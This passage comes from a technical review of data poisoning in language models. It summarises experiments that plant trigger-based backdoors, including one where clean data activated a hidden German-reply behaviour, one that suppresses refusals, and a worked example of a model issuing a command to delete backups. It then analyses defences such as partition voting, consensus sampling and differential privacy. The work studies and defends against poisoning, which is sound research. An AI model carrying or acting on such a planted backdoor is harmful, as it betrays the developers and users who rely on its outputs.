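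The attack became much weaker at lower shares. With the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, success over 32 attempts was 20.0% at a share of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% (50,000 documents) and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). Each figure comes from a single run, so the slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise. With 250 documents, which had been enough for gibberish, the rate was 0% in all five runs across three model sizes.

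These runs limit the claim that count alone matters, but they do not contradict Souly and colleagues, who measured a simpler behaviour and mostly did so before any further training. The number of documents needed to plant one behaviour is a poor guide to the number needed for another, especially if the second has to survive later training. A higher count also did not always make the poisoning more effective. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents among 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% with the rare string, while models of the same size trained on about ten times as many among 100 billion tokens averaged 4.0%. The 20.8% figure is again from one run.

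### When clean data strengthens the poison

In the experiments so far, clean data mixed with the poison either made little difference or kept the backdoor confined to its trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* reports cases in which a backdoor appeared only after the researchers added clean data.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to continue lists of numbers. The 5,000 poisoned examples had the name Michael in the prompt, and their answers came from a copy of the same model instructed to reply only in German. These answers contained only numbers, but earlier research had found that a model can pick up traits from a copy of itself through such data. The clean examples had other names or none, and their answers came from the original model. They then asked the fine-tuned model everyday questions, such as what its favourite colour was,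 and counted the replies in German.

After training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the model never replied in German. After training on the same examples plus 100,000 clean ones, it replied in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. The poisoned examples alone still had no effect when the researchers trained on them for as many steps as on the mixture, so longer training does not explain the difference. Even with 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, at most 4% of the model's replies were in German.

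The researchers also varied the share of poisoned examples in a training set of 30,000. The rate of German replies was 0% with no poisoned examples, reached 58.7% when they made up 30% of the data, and was 0% again when all the data were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate at 30% was only 36.7% and the peak was at 35%, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain. Another model, Gemma 3 4B, behaved very differently in two training sets of different sizes, although 2.5% of the examples were poisoned in both. It never replied in German with 750 poisoned examples out of 30,000, but in the one run with 2,500 out of 100,000, it did so 92% of the time.

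The number of poisoned examples still mattered. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned examples, while 500 gave a rate of 18% and 1,500 gave 70%. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data for the poisoning to work. When general instructions and answers replaced the clean number lists, the rate was 0%.

### A regression account

The researchers explain these results with ridge regression, a method that fits a line to data while penalising large coefficients. All the poisoned examples contain both the number task and the name Michael, so it is unclear from them which of the two goes with German. Clean examples contain the task without the name or any German, which suggests that German goes with the name.

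Let t be the part of the German trait that the model attributes to the task, and m the part it attributes to the name. A poisoned example has both features and the full trait, so its error is 1 − t − m. A clean example has only the task and no trait, so its error is t. With n poisoned and N clean examples, the model minimises

n(1 − t − m)² + Nt² + at² + cm²

The last two terms are the penalty for departing from the original model. The task is a much more prominent feature of the prompt than a single name, so attributing the trait to the task takes a smaller change, and a is much smaller than c. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

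n(1 − t − m) = cm = (a + N)t

and therefore

m = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + N))

Everyday questions do not contain the number task, so only m affects their answers. The table uses a = 50 and c = 1,500, which the researchers chose for illustration.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Attributed to the task (t) | Attributed to the name (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
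| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Without clean data, the model links German almost entirely to the task because that link is easier to learn, and adding poisoned examples does not change this. With 100,000 clean examples, linking German to the task would cause an error on every one of them, so the model links it to the name instead. With n poisoned examples, m cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n), however much clean data is added.

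If the clean data only partly resemble the poison, the formula uses qN in place of N, where q is between 0 and 1. Completely unrelated data have a q of 0 and no effect. The formula also explains the peak at an intermediate share. When the total is fixed, a very small n makes c/n large and a very small N makes c/(a + N) large, and either keeps m low. The peak is at one half if the clean examples match the poison perfectly and at a lower share if they match less well.

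The account is incomplete. It predicts that poisoned examples can never have much effect alone, but Gemma 3 4B learned the backdoor from 50,000 of them without any clean data. It also predicts that more clean data of the right kind always helps the model learn the backdoor. But with 500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of German replies was between 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean examples and at most 2% with 200,000. One likely reason is that most batches in the larger dataset contained no poisoned examples.

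### Why local share is not an upper bound

For the idealised learner, the shift at an input x is at most the local share w(x). In fine-tuned language models, the shift can exceed this bound. None of the poisoned examples contained a question about favourite colours or a reply in German, so on any ordinary reading the contributor's local share for such questions was zero. But the rate of German replies to questions that mentioned Michael rose from 0% to 72%, so the average shift on these questions was at least 0.72.

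In a simpler experiment from the same study, the researchers trained a small image classifier. They added a white patch to one corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. Every training image of a 5, 6, 8 or 9 had the correct label and no patch in that corner. After training on these data and 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, the classifier labelled 60.5% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When trained without the clean images, it did so for only 9.8%. Hu and colleagues likewise found that their file-path trigger worked as well with paths that appeared in no poisoned document as with paths that did.

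The bound can be made to hold by counting every example with the name Michael as relevant to every question with that name. The poisoned examples would then make up all the relevant fine-tuning data, so w(x) would be 1 and the bound would rule nothing out. This choice would also require knowing beforehand that the model would generalise by name and not by task, which in this experiment depended on the clean data.

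However relevance is defined, adding other people's data can never raise a contributor's share, either overall or on a particular input. If influence followed share, adding the 100,000 clean examples could not have increased the contributor's influence, but it raised the rate of German replies from 0% to 72%. A developer who tested the contributor's documents by themselves would have found nothing wrong with them.

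The bound on average influence relies on the same step, since it averages w(x) over inputs, so it is also unproven for real networks. In this experiment, questions without the name did not produce more German, so they gave no sign that the bound failed.

### Preferences between named companies

Some effects do increase with share. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether comments on public web pages could influence a model's preferences between competitors, such as Boeing and Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that contained a controlled share of text favouring one company, without posting anything on real sites. They then checked how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped.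 The attack used no trigger, so the test covered ordinary questions about the companies.

In the largest model, the rate was 52.5% without poisoning. Poisoning raised it by 11.2 percentage points at a poisoned share of 0.001%, by 18.7 points at 0.01% and by 19.0 points at 0.1%. A hundredfold increase in share made the effect only 1.7 times as large. In the smallest model, the same increase made the effect about six times as large, from 3.0 to 18.6 points.

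Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the shares can be converted into approximate numbers of poisoned tokens.

| Model | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 260 million | 0.001% | 104,000 | 6.5 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
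| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 |

The 709-million-parameter model reached about the same effect as the smallest model with a tenth of the share, and in both comparisons the number of poisoned tokens was similar. Count therefore seems to predict these results better than share, up to a ceiling of around 20 points. The preference rises gradually from the smallest amounts tested, so the count does not act as a threshold.

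Clean instruction tuning removed most of the effect. In the largest model, a rise of 2.3 to 3.3 points remained at all three shares. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest share, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoor through clean training. Instruction tuning may affect a general preference more than a behaviour tied to a trigger, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

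### Memorised facts and limited capacity

Share matters more clearly when a model has to memorise specific text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, repeating some of them up to 256 times. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the inserted text less well than models trained on 100 billion. The models also tended to forget text that stopped appearing partway through training.

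*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper dependence on share. The researchers mixed invented biographies with web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the data or less, but recalled about 80% of the details when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped below such a threshold. At a share of 20%, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

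Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the average loss most. If biographies are a small part of the data, storing a birthplace reduces the loss less than using the same capacity for patterns in ordinary web text. Larger models have capacity to spare, so their threshold is lower.

This may also explain why backdoors are less sensitive to dilution. The smallest data set in these experiments held 320,000 biographies with five facts each, while a backdoor can be a single rule that applies to every poisoned document. Such a rule needs little capacity, so even a small model can learn it. If this is right, share should matter more to a contributor who wants a model to learn thousands of unrelated facts than to one who wants it to learn a single response. No experiment described here has varied the number of rules while holding everything else fixed.

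### How far the results reach

Share helps somewhat to predict average performance, as Halder and colleagues found when they compared the loss on clean data with the poison rate. The number of poisoned examples is better for predicting a behaviour tied to a rare trigger, but only after someone has tested the same behaviour in a similar model with similar training. Reported thresholds range from about 50 examples to about 1,000, and Hu and colleagues found no effect on their agents at 250 documents and only a weak one at 2,500. When a model could associate a behaviour with either the trigger or the task, the effect also depended on whether other people's data contained the task without the trigger.

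A developer could cap the number of documents from each contributor instead of their percentage of the training set, which would at least stop the limit from growing with the set. But none of these experiments establishes a safe number. A failure to plant a backdoor with 100 documents shows only that one kind of document failed with one training method, and Hu and colleagues' results show how much the kind of document can matter.

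The evidence is also limited to fairly small models. The largest that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger ones. *ToxScreen* (2026), which covers models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, found no consistent trend with size. A backdoor that caused wrong classifications worked well in most models, including the largest, but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. That model was among the most vulnerable to a second backdoor, which stopped it from refusing harmful requests. A third backdoor, which changed the sentiment of the output, worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed in those with 7 and 70 billion.

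Most of the behaviours were simple, such as writing gibberish, switching languages or producing one fixed command. A backdoor that made a coding agent insert a different subtle flaw into each program might need far more data, or might not survive further training. Hu and colleagues leave this question open.

In all the backdoor experiments, the researchers had chosen the trigger themselves, so they could measure a success rate of 92.7% with a thousand prompts. A developer who received the same model without knowing the trigger would have only the ordinary results, which were nearly identical to those of a clean model.

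## Bounds from models trained on separate parts of the data

A developer can limit the effect of a trigger without finding it by dividing the training data into parts, keeping each contributor's data within a single part, and training a separate model on each part. The developer then makes the system's answer depend on how far the models agree. Each contributor can corrupt at most one model, whatever the trigger is.

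### Partition voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed a method of this kind for classifiers. It has four steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train one model on each part, using nothing from the other parts.
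3. Show a new input to all k models and output the answer with the most votes.
4. Compute the certificate, which is half the winner's lead over the runner-up, rounded down.

The hash must depend only on the example. If it depended on the example's position in a list, inserting one example could move all the later ones into different parts and change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. Adding or removing one example then changes one part, and therefore at most one vote.

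Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 380. Each change to the training data can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. The lead is 240, so 120 changes can produce at most a tie. The certificate is 120 if the tie-breaking rule favours the original answer, and 119 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one version and adds another, possibly in a different part.

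The certificate does not depend on how models generalise, because it treats any model whose training data includes a changed example as fully under the attacker's control. This is a major advantage over limits on a contributor's share of the data. A vote certificate would have held even where clean data activated a backdoor, because the poisoned examples could have affected only the models trained on them.

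The early results varied widely between tasks. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions that the vote provably withstood on at least half of the test images.

| Task | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
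| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

Each digit model was trained on about 20 images and was right only half the time, but the models made different mistakes, so the vote was usually right. Photographs are harder to learn. Splitting them into 250 parts instead of 50 lowered the certificate from nine to five and the accuracy to 55.7%, because each model then had only 200 images, too few to learn much from. A certificate can never exceed half the number of models, but adding models helps only while each still has enough data.

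### Sorting by contributor

A certificate that counts examples gives little protection against a contributor who sends thousands of them. With 1,000 parts, someone who sends 10,000 documents will have a few in almost every part. Applying the hash to the contributor's identity instead of the document puts all of a contributor's documents in the same part, so adding, deleting or rewriting any number of them changes at most one vote. The vote of 620 to 380 then withstands changes by 120 contributors, however many documents each of them sends.

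For a single contributor, a lead of three votes is always enough, so the shift is 0 on every input with at least that lead. On closer votes it can be 1. A developer who wants a bound on every input can instead pick one of the k models at random for each reply. If p₁ is the output distribution of the contributor's model and q₁ is what that distribution would be without the contributor, the shift is

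(1/k) · TV(p₁, q₁) ≤ 1/k

With 1,000 models, no contributor can change the probability of any output by more than 0.001. But each reply comes from a single model trained on a thousandth of the data, with no vote among the models to correct its mistakes. If a contributor has corrupted one model, someone who types the trigger a thousand times can expect to reach that model about once.

Sorting by contributor requires knowing who contributed what. A person with 121 accounts counts as 121 contributors and could overturn the vote of 620 to 380. Copying causes a similar problem, because a press release that fifty websites reprint can enter fifty parts. Vyas and colleagues need to keep all copies of a copyrighted work together. They suggest grouping documents by content or by information such as authorship, but expect any such grouping to be approximate.

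Useful contributors lose influence too. An encyclopaedia is used to train only one of the 1,000 models, so, like any other contributor, it can affect only one vote. The developer could add trusted sources to every part, but the bound would not apply to their influence.

### Certificates for generated text

Certificates for some language tasks are now much larger than the early ones for photographs. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* describes a system of 500 models that vote on which of 150 software tools to use for a request. Each model starts from the same pretrained model with 1 billion parameters and is fine-tuned on a different 100 of the 50,000 examples. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the fine-tuning data, to make the system call a different tool. The vote picked the right tool 67%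 of the time, compared with 40% for the pretrained model without fine-tuning.

The models could probably learn from so few examples because they had already trained on a large body of text. The certificate does not cover that text, and anything a contributor had planted there would be in all 500 models.

These certificates concern specified wrong answers, which can be much harder for an attacker to produce than some other change in the answer. Suppose 100 models cast 50 votes for answer A, 45 for B and 5 for a harmful answer C. Changing three votes can make B win. To make C win, the attacker must change 29, leaving 34 votes for C and 33 for each of the others. A developer who only needs to rule out C can therefore give a guarantee that holds against many more changed votes than one who needs to rule out every change in the answer. This is the voting version of limiting the probability of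 a set of unwanted answers.

Long replies are more difficult because each token depends on the ones before it. The models therefore vote on one token at a time, and the certificate for a passage is the smallest among its tokens. In tests with 20 models fine-tuned on human preference data, simple voting guaranteed an average of about six tokens if one example was changed, and less than one token if nine were. Guarantees against one particular harmful continuation lasted for 20 to 25 tokens if one example was changed, and for eight or nine tokens if nine were. The models can also vote on whole phrases, which is faster, but small differences in wording then split the vote.

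Voting can help even where no certificate applies. In one test, the attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data, enough to reach every part. The attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against a vote of 20 models.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on what any defence can achieve. They conjecture that if even the best learner needs n clean examples to answer a particular input reliably, then an attacker can reduce any learner trained on N examples to guessing on that input by changing about N/n of them, up to a constant factor.

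In the simplest case that Wang and colleagues prove, m equally common inputs have unrelated answers, so a learner can only memorise them. It needs about m examples before it is likely to have seen any given input, so n is about m. A training set of size N contains about N/m examples of each input, and an attacker who replaces all the examples of one input leaves the learner with no information about that input's true answer.

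Partition voting comes close to this limit. If each part has n examples, there are N/n models. Suppose the right answer leads the most common wrong one by a fraction Δ of the votes. The certificate is then about

ΔN / (2n)

With a million examples, 1,000 per part and a vote of 62% to 38%, the certificate is again 120. A learner that needs fewer examples allows more parts and larger certificates. Wang and colleagues also trained their learners on altered copies of the images, which roughly doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on the traffic signs at similar accuracy.

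The conjecture does not fit questions on which people are almost evenly divided. If 51% of people answer yes, a learner needs about 10,000 answers to tell reliably that yes is more common. With a million answers, N/n is 100, but an attacker would have to switch about 10,000 answers to produce a tie, because yes leads by about 20,000. The conjecture is more accurate for questions with a clear answer that few people have written about.

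For such questions, the bound allows little protection. If ten documents in a million give the year in which a village bridge was built, a learner needs about 100,000 documents to expect to see one of them, so N/n is ten. If only one document gives the year, N/n is one. No learner can distinguish a single truthful source from a single false one without other information. The error rates for attacks on a known input follow the same pattern, because each additional question with an unrelated answer raises the VC dimension d.

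When the developer sorts by contributor, the number of independent contributors at each input matters, not the number of documents. Suppose ten contributors have written about the bridge and each is in a different one of 1,000 parts. At most ten models have learned the year, and the other 990 can outvote them if enough of them give the same wrong answer. Letting models abstain when they have no relevant data, as Wang and colleagues did with one type of learner, reduces this problem. The vote might then be ten to zero, which withstands up to five corrupted models. If the local historian is the only source, the vote is one to zero, and the system must either give an answer that depends entirely on one contributor or give none. Capping each source's share of a topic's documents helps only partly, since it also requires the topic to have other sources.

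### Near access-freeness

Voting on whole replies works badly because two models rarely write exactly the same text. Vyas and colleagues instead compare a model's probabilities with those of their safe model, trained without a given copyrighted work. A model p is k-near access-free on prompt x if, for every reply y,

log₂ [p(y|x) / safe(y|x)] ≤ k

The limit k is measured in bits, so no reply or set of replies can be more than 2ᵏ times as likely under p as under the safe model. If the safe model would reproduce a certain poem by accident once in a billion replies, a model within 10 bits of it would reproduce the poem at most about once in a million replies.

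To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues divide the data into two halves so that each work is in only one of them, and train a model on each half. On every prompt, they give each reply the smaller of its two probabilities, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

p(y|x) = min{q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)} / Z(x)

A poem that only one model has memorised gets the low probability that the other model assigns to it. The sum of the smaller probabilities, Z(x), equals 1 − TV(q₁, q₂), and p(y|x) is at most q₁(y|x)/Z(x) and at most q₂(y|x)/Z(x). One of the two models is safe for any given work, so the bound in bits is

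k = −log₂[1 − TV(q₁, q₂)]

If the distance between the two models is 0.5 on a prompt, the bound is 1 bit, and if the distance is 0.999, it is about 10 bits.

The construction works for contributors as well as for copyrighted works. If all of a contributor's documents are in one half of the data, the probability of any set of unwanted replies is at most 1/Z(x) times its probability under the model trained on the other half. The bound is therefore stronger where the two models agree more closely.

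### A trigger that captures one model

A successful trigger makes the models' outputs differ. Suppose one contributor has trained the first model to give a command that deletes a company's backups whenever a certain phrase appears. On a prompt with the phrase, this model gives the command with probability 0.999, and otherwise behaves like the second model, which gives the command once in a million replies.

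| Reply | First model | Second model | Smaller probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| All ordinary replies | 0.001 | 0.999999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The combined model deletes the backups once in a thousand replies. That is much less often than the first model but a thousand times more often than the second, which the bound of 10 bits allows. If the first model always gave the command, taking the minimum would give every ordinary reply probability 0, and rescaling would raise the command's probability from one in a million to 1. The bound would then be about 20 bits, too loose to give any protection.

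Skipping the rescaling fixes this. The system then outputs each reply with the smaller of its two probabilities and abstains the rest of the time. The command's probability stays at one in a million no matter how much control the contributor has over the first model. But the system abstains on at least 99.9% of prompts with the phrase, so a contributor can still prevent it from answering them. Abstaining instead of answering also changes the output, so the shift is close to 1. Abstention can therefore enforce a limit on unwanted replies, but not a pointwise bound on total variation distance.

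Vyas and colleagues also describe a method that samples replies from a model trained on all the data until it accepts one. It rejects any reply that is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under this model as under at least one of the two half-data models. If the full model behaves like the captured one in the table, the method rejects the command every time and finds an ordinary reply after about 1,000 tries. If the full model and the captured one always give the command, the method never accepts a reply, so the system again needs a rule for when to stop.

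### Consensus sampling

With a third model, the system can usually answer even if a contributor has captured one of them. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give an algorithm for k models, of which at least s are assumed to be safe, though nobody needs to know which. In each round, it picks a model at random, draws a reply from it and accepts the reply with probability

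(average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all k probabilities)

If the algorithm has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains. The probability of an unwanted reply is at most R times its average probability under the s safest models. This bound holds for every prompt and every set of unwanted replies, so the developer does not have to define the set in advance.

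Suppose each contributor's documents go to only one of three models, and one contributor has made the model trained on its documents always give the command to delete the backups when the trigger appears. The other two models behave identically and give the command once in a million replies. With s = 2, each round has about a 50% chance of accepting an ordinary reply, so after ten rounds the system abstains about 0.1% of the time and gives the command with probability at most one in 100,000.

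The output distributions of honest models rarely overlap this much on long replies. Suppose two models differ only in that one writes "begin" 60% of the time and "start" 40% of the time, while the other does the reverse. Their distributions overlap by 80% for a single choice, but by only about 4% for a text with 100 such choices. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect more overlap in constrained answers, such as binary decisions, than in long free-form text.

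They tested the algorithm on 30 prompts with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number, and abstentions fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But the other two sources were the same image model, so this was an easy test of overlap. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that stores rejected replies. When the original algorithm would abstain, the variant randomly either abstains or returns a stored reply. This reduces abstentions but lets some replies that failed the agreement test reach the user.

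### Many prompts, and prompts that contain the ideas

Aloni Cohen, in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-freeness can fail to prevent copying in two ways. One involves a prompt that describes a work's ideas without quoting it, which an ordinary user could type. Cohen constructs a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas and reproduces it when a prompt matches that description. One of the two half-data models then returns the work with probability 1, while the other gives it only a tiny probability. As with the fully captured model, taking the minimum and rescaling makes the combined model return the work every time. The theorem does not contradict the bound of Vyas and colleagues, because that bound depends on the prompt and is too weak to be useful for this one.

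The other failure occurs even if k is very small on every prompt. Suppose the safe model answers a question by tossing a fair coin, and the trained model says yes 51% of the time if some hidden bit of the training data is 1 and 49% if it is 0. Each answer is within 0.03 bits of the safe model, but 40,000 answers reveal the hidden bit with near certainty. A user can repeat this for other bits to recover the whole training set. Cohen's proof covers any k above zero, though a smaller k requires more prompts.

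Repeated prompting weakens the limits on a contributor's influence in the same way, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge for their method. A developer who wants to protect a long series of prompts must divide the permitted risk among them.

Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. The practical objections are that it is hard to find all copies of a work, the method needs extra computation, and quality may fall.

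### Noise set by disagreement

A system can add noise to the models' vote instead of abstaining when they disagree. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, formed 128 overlapping subsets from 2,064 documents, with each document in exactly 64 subsets. They fine-tuned a copy of the small language model GPT-2 on each subset and picked one subset at random as the real one. The noise is meant to hide which subset was picked, and therefore whether it contains any particular document.

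For each token, all 128 models vote. The system adds noise to the real model's vote, adding more when the votes differ more, and outputs the winning token. At about 83% of positions, all the votes were the same and no noise was needed. The system kept 74% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. At the same setting, an attacker can correctly guess whether the real subset contains a given document at most 51.08% of the time, even after a million tokens, compared with 50% for random guessing. Generating text took five times as long as with a single model.

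This method protects privacy without preventing influence. In one test, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani forced all 64 models whose subsets contained a certain document to output a string from it. With enough noise, the system produced the string about half the time, whether or not the real subset contained the document. The document's presence in the real subset therefore changed the string's probability by close to 0. But if the contributor had never sent the document, none of the 128 models would have voted for the string, so sending it raised the probability by about 0.5. To limit influence, a developer has to keep a contributor's data out of most of the models, and here every document was in half of them.

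### Computation and smaller training sets

Training many models need not take longer than training one, because each example goes to only one of them. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared the two approaches on 1.28 million small images from 1,000 categories. A single network took 5.3 hours to train, while sixteen narrower networks, each trained on a sixteenth of the images, took 2.9 hours in total. Classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds with the sixteen networks and 14 seconds with the single one, because every image had to go through all sixteen.

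Using more models can greatly increase the computation needed for each answer. The system of 500 tool-choosing models took 150 seconds to respond on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but not the extra computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell from 67% to 54% and the median certificate fell from 249 examples to 163.

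Wang and Feizi also found that the ratio N/n from the Lethal Dose Conjecture is a practical estimate of how many models a developer can use before accuracy drops. This limit could be severe for language models trained from scratch. Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model saw about 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 100 models would give each 2.6 billion, enough for only 130 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Voting among 100 such models can correct mistakes that differ from model to model, but it can't add an ability that models of that size never learn.

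## Bounds from differential privacy

Partitioning limits a contributor's influence by keeping its documents away from most of the models. Differential privacy is a way to train a single model on all the data while making the training insensitive to any one unit, such as a document or everything one person sends. Researchers developed it to stop published results from revealing personal information. It also limits influence, because a unit whose removal hardly changes the trained model can't have much effect on what the model writes.

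### The definition

Suppose a training method M makes random choices, so that the same data can lead to different models. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one unit. In the standard definition, which Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, explain at length, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

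Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε is 0.1, one unit can multiply the probability that training produces any given kind of model by at most about 1.105, and if ε is 2, by at most about 7.4. δ is a small allowance for exceptions, often less than one divided by the number of units. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, call values of ε below 10 reasonable and below 1 strong, but even 1 is high for limiting influence, because it allows a factor of about 2.7.

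To see why, let p and q be the probabilities of some set of outcomes with and without the unit. The definition gives p ≤ e^ε q + δ. Applied to all the other outcomes, with the two training sets exchanged, it gives 1 − q ≤ e^ε(1 − p) + δ. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

When δ is negligible, the shift is therefore at most 0.05 for ε = 0.1, 0.46 for ε = 1 and 0.76 for ε = 2. Answering each prompt with one of 20 separately trained models, picked at random, also gives a bound of 0.05.

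The definition limits a unit's effect on unlikely outcomes much more tightly. If a model trained without the unit would delete a company's backups with probability one in a million, adding the unit when ε is 2 can raise that probability to at most 7.4 in a million plus δ. An ε too large to protect a close vote can therefore still keep a dangerous command unlikely.

### Private gradient descent

Ordinary training repeatedly picks a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss for the batch and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Private gradient descent changes this procedure as follows:

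1. Put each unit in the batch with the same small probability, independently of the others.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each unit in the batch. If a gradient is longer than a threshold C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.
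5. After the last step, calculate the total ε and δ for the whole run.

Clipping prevents one extreme example from outweighing many ordinary ones. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, a poisoned document whose gradient has length 40 contributes no more to the update than one whose gradient has length 1. The noise then hides most of a single unit's remaining influence.

As of September 2025, VaultGemma, with 1 billion parameters, was the largest openly released language model that Google had trained from scratch with differential privacy. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 text sequences per batch and a noise multiplier σ of 0.614. The batches had to be huge because noise is added to all billion parameters. After division by the batch size, the noise vector is about 0.04 times as long as the clipping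 threshold. With 500 sequences per batch, it would have been about 39 times as long as the threshold, and therefore at least that many times as long as the average gradient.

The final calculation, called privacy accounting, depends on how often each unit appears in a batch. VaultGemma's training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each sequence appeared in about four of the 100,000 batches. For each step, the calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the step's result under the two training sets. Some of these logarithms are positive and others negative, and the distribution of their total over all steps determines which pairs of ε and δ hold. Adding up the worst case for every step would greatly overstate the risk.

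### Every prompt, but not every model

The differential privacy guarantee for a trained model also covers everything the model writes. Pillutla and colleagues state the general rule, known as post-processing, that no calculation on a differentially private result can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. Prompting the model and sampling an answer does not use that data again, so the same ε and δ apply to every prompt, including one with a trigger that only the contributor knows.

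The differential privacy guarantee also holds however many prompts a user types, since all the answers come from the same model. Near access-freeness gives a separate bound for each prompt. Later fine-tuning on other people's data doesn't weaken the differential privacy guarantee. Because the definition of differential privacy covers every possible set of other data, it also covers cases in which clean data activate a backdoor.

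Differential privacy is stricter than a pointwise bound in one respect. In the earlier example, training without the contributor's data produces a model that outputs yes half the time. Training with the data produces, with equal probability, a model that always outputs yes or one that always outputs no. The shift is 0, but the probability of getting a model that always outputs yes rises from 0 to one half, which differential privacy with small ε and δ does not allow.

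The probabilities still refer to many possible training runs, while a developer usually has only one finished model. If one run in a thousand would produce a model with some fault without the contributor, then with the contributor and ε = 0.1, up to 1.105 runs in a thousand could. A developer who gets one of those runs has a faulty model, however rare such runs are. The definition also does not require a finished model trained with the contributor to give similar answers to one trained without them.

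### Larger groups of units

VaultGemma's published guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with one sequence of 1,024 tokens as the unit of privacy. The developers split long documents into several sequences, packed short ones together, and sampled some documents up to seven times. Each copy of a repeated sequence counts as a separate unit.

A contributor who supplies k units can have much more influence than ε suggests. To find the limit, change the units one at a time, so that each training set differs from the next in a single unit. Every change multiplies the bound by e^ε and adds δ, so after k changes

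Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

The table applies this to an outcome that would have a probability of one in a million without the contributor.

| Sequences from the contributor | Group ε | Factor e^(kε) | Largest probability of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | No limit |
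| 410 | 820 | about 10³⁵⁶ | No limit |

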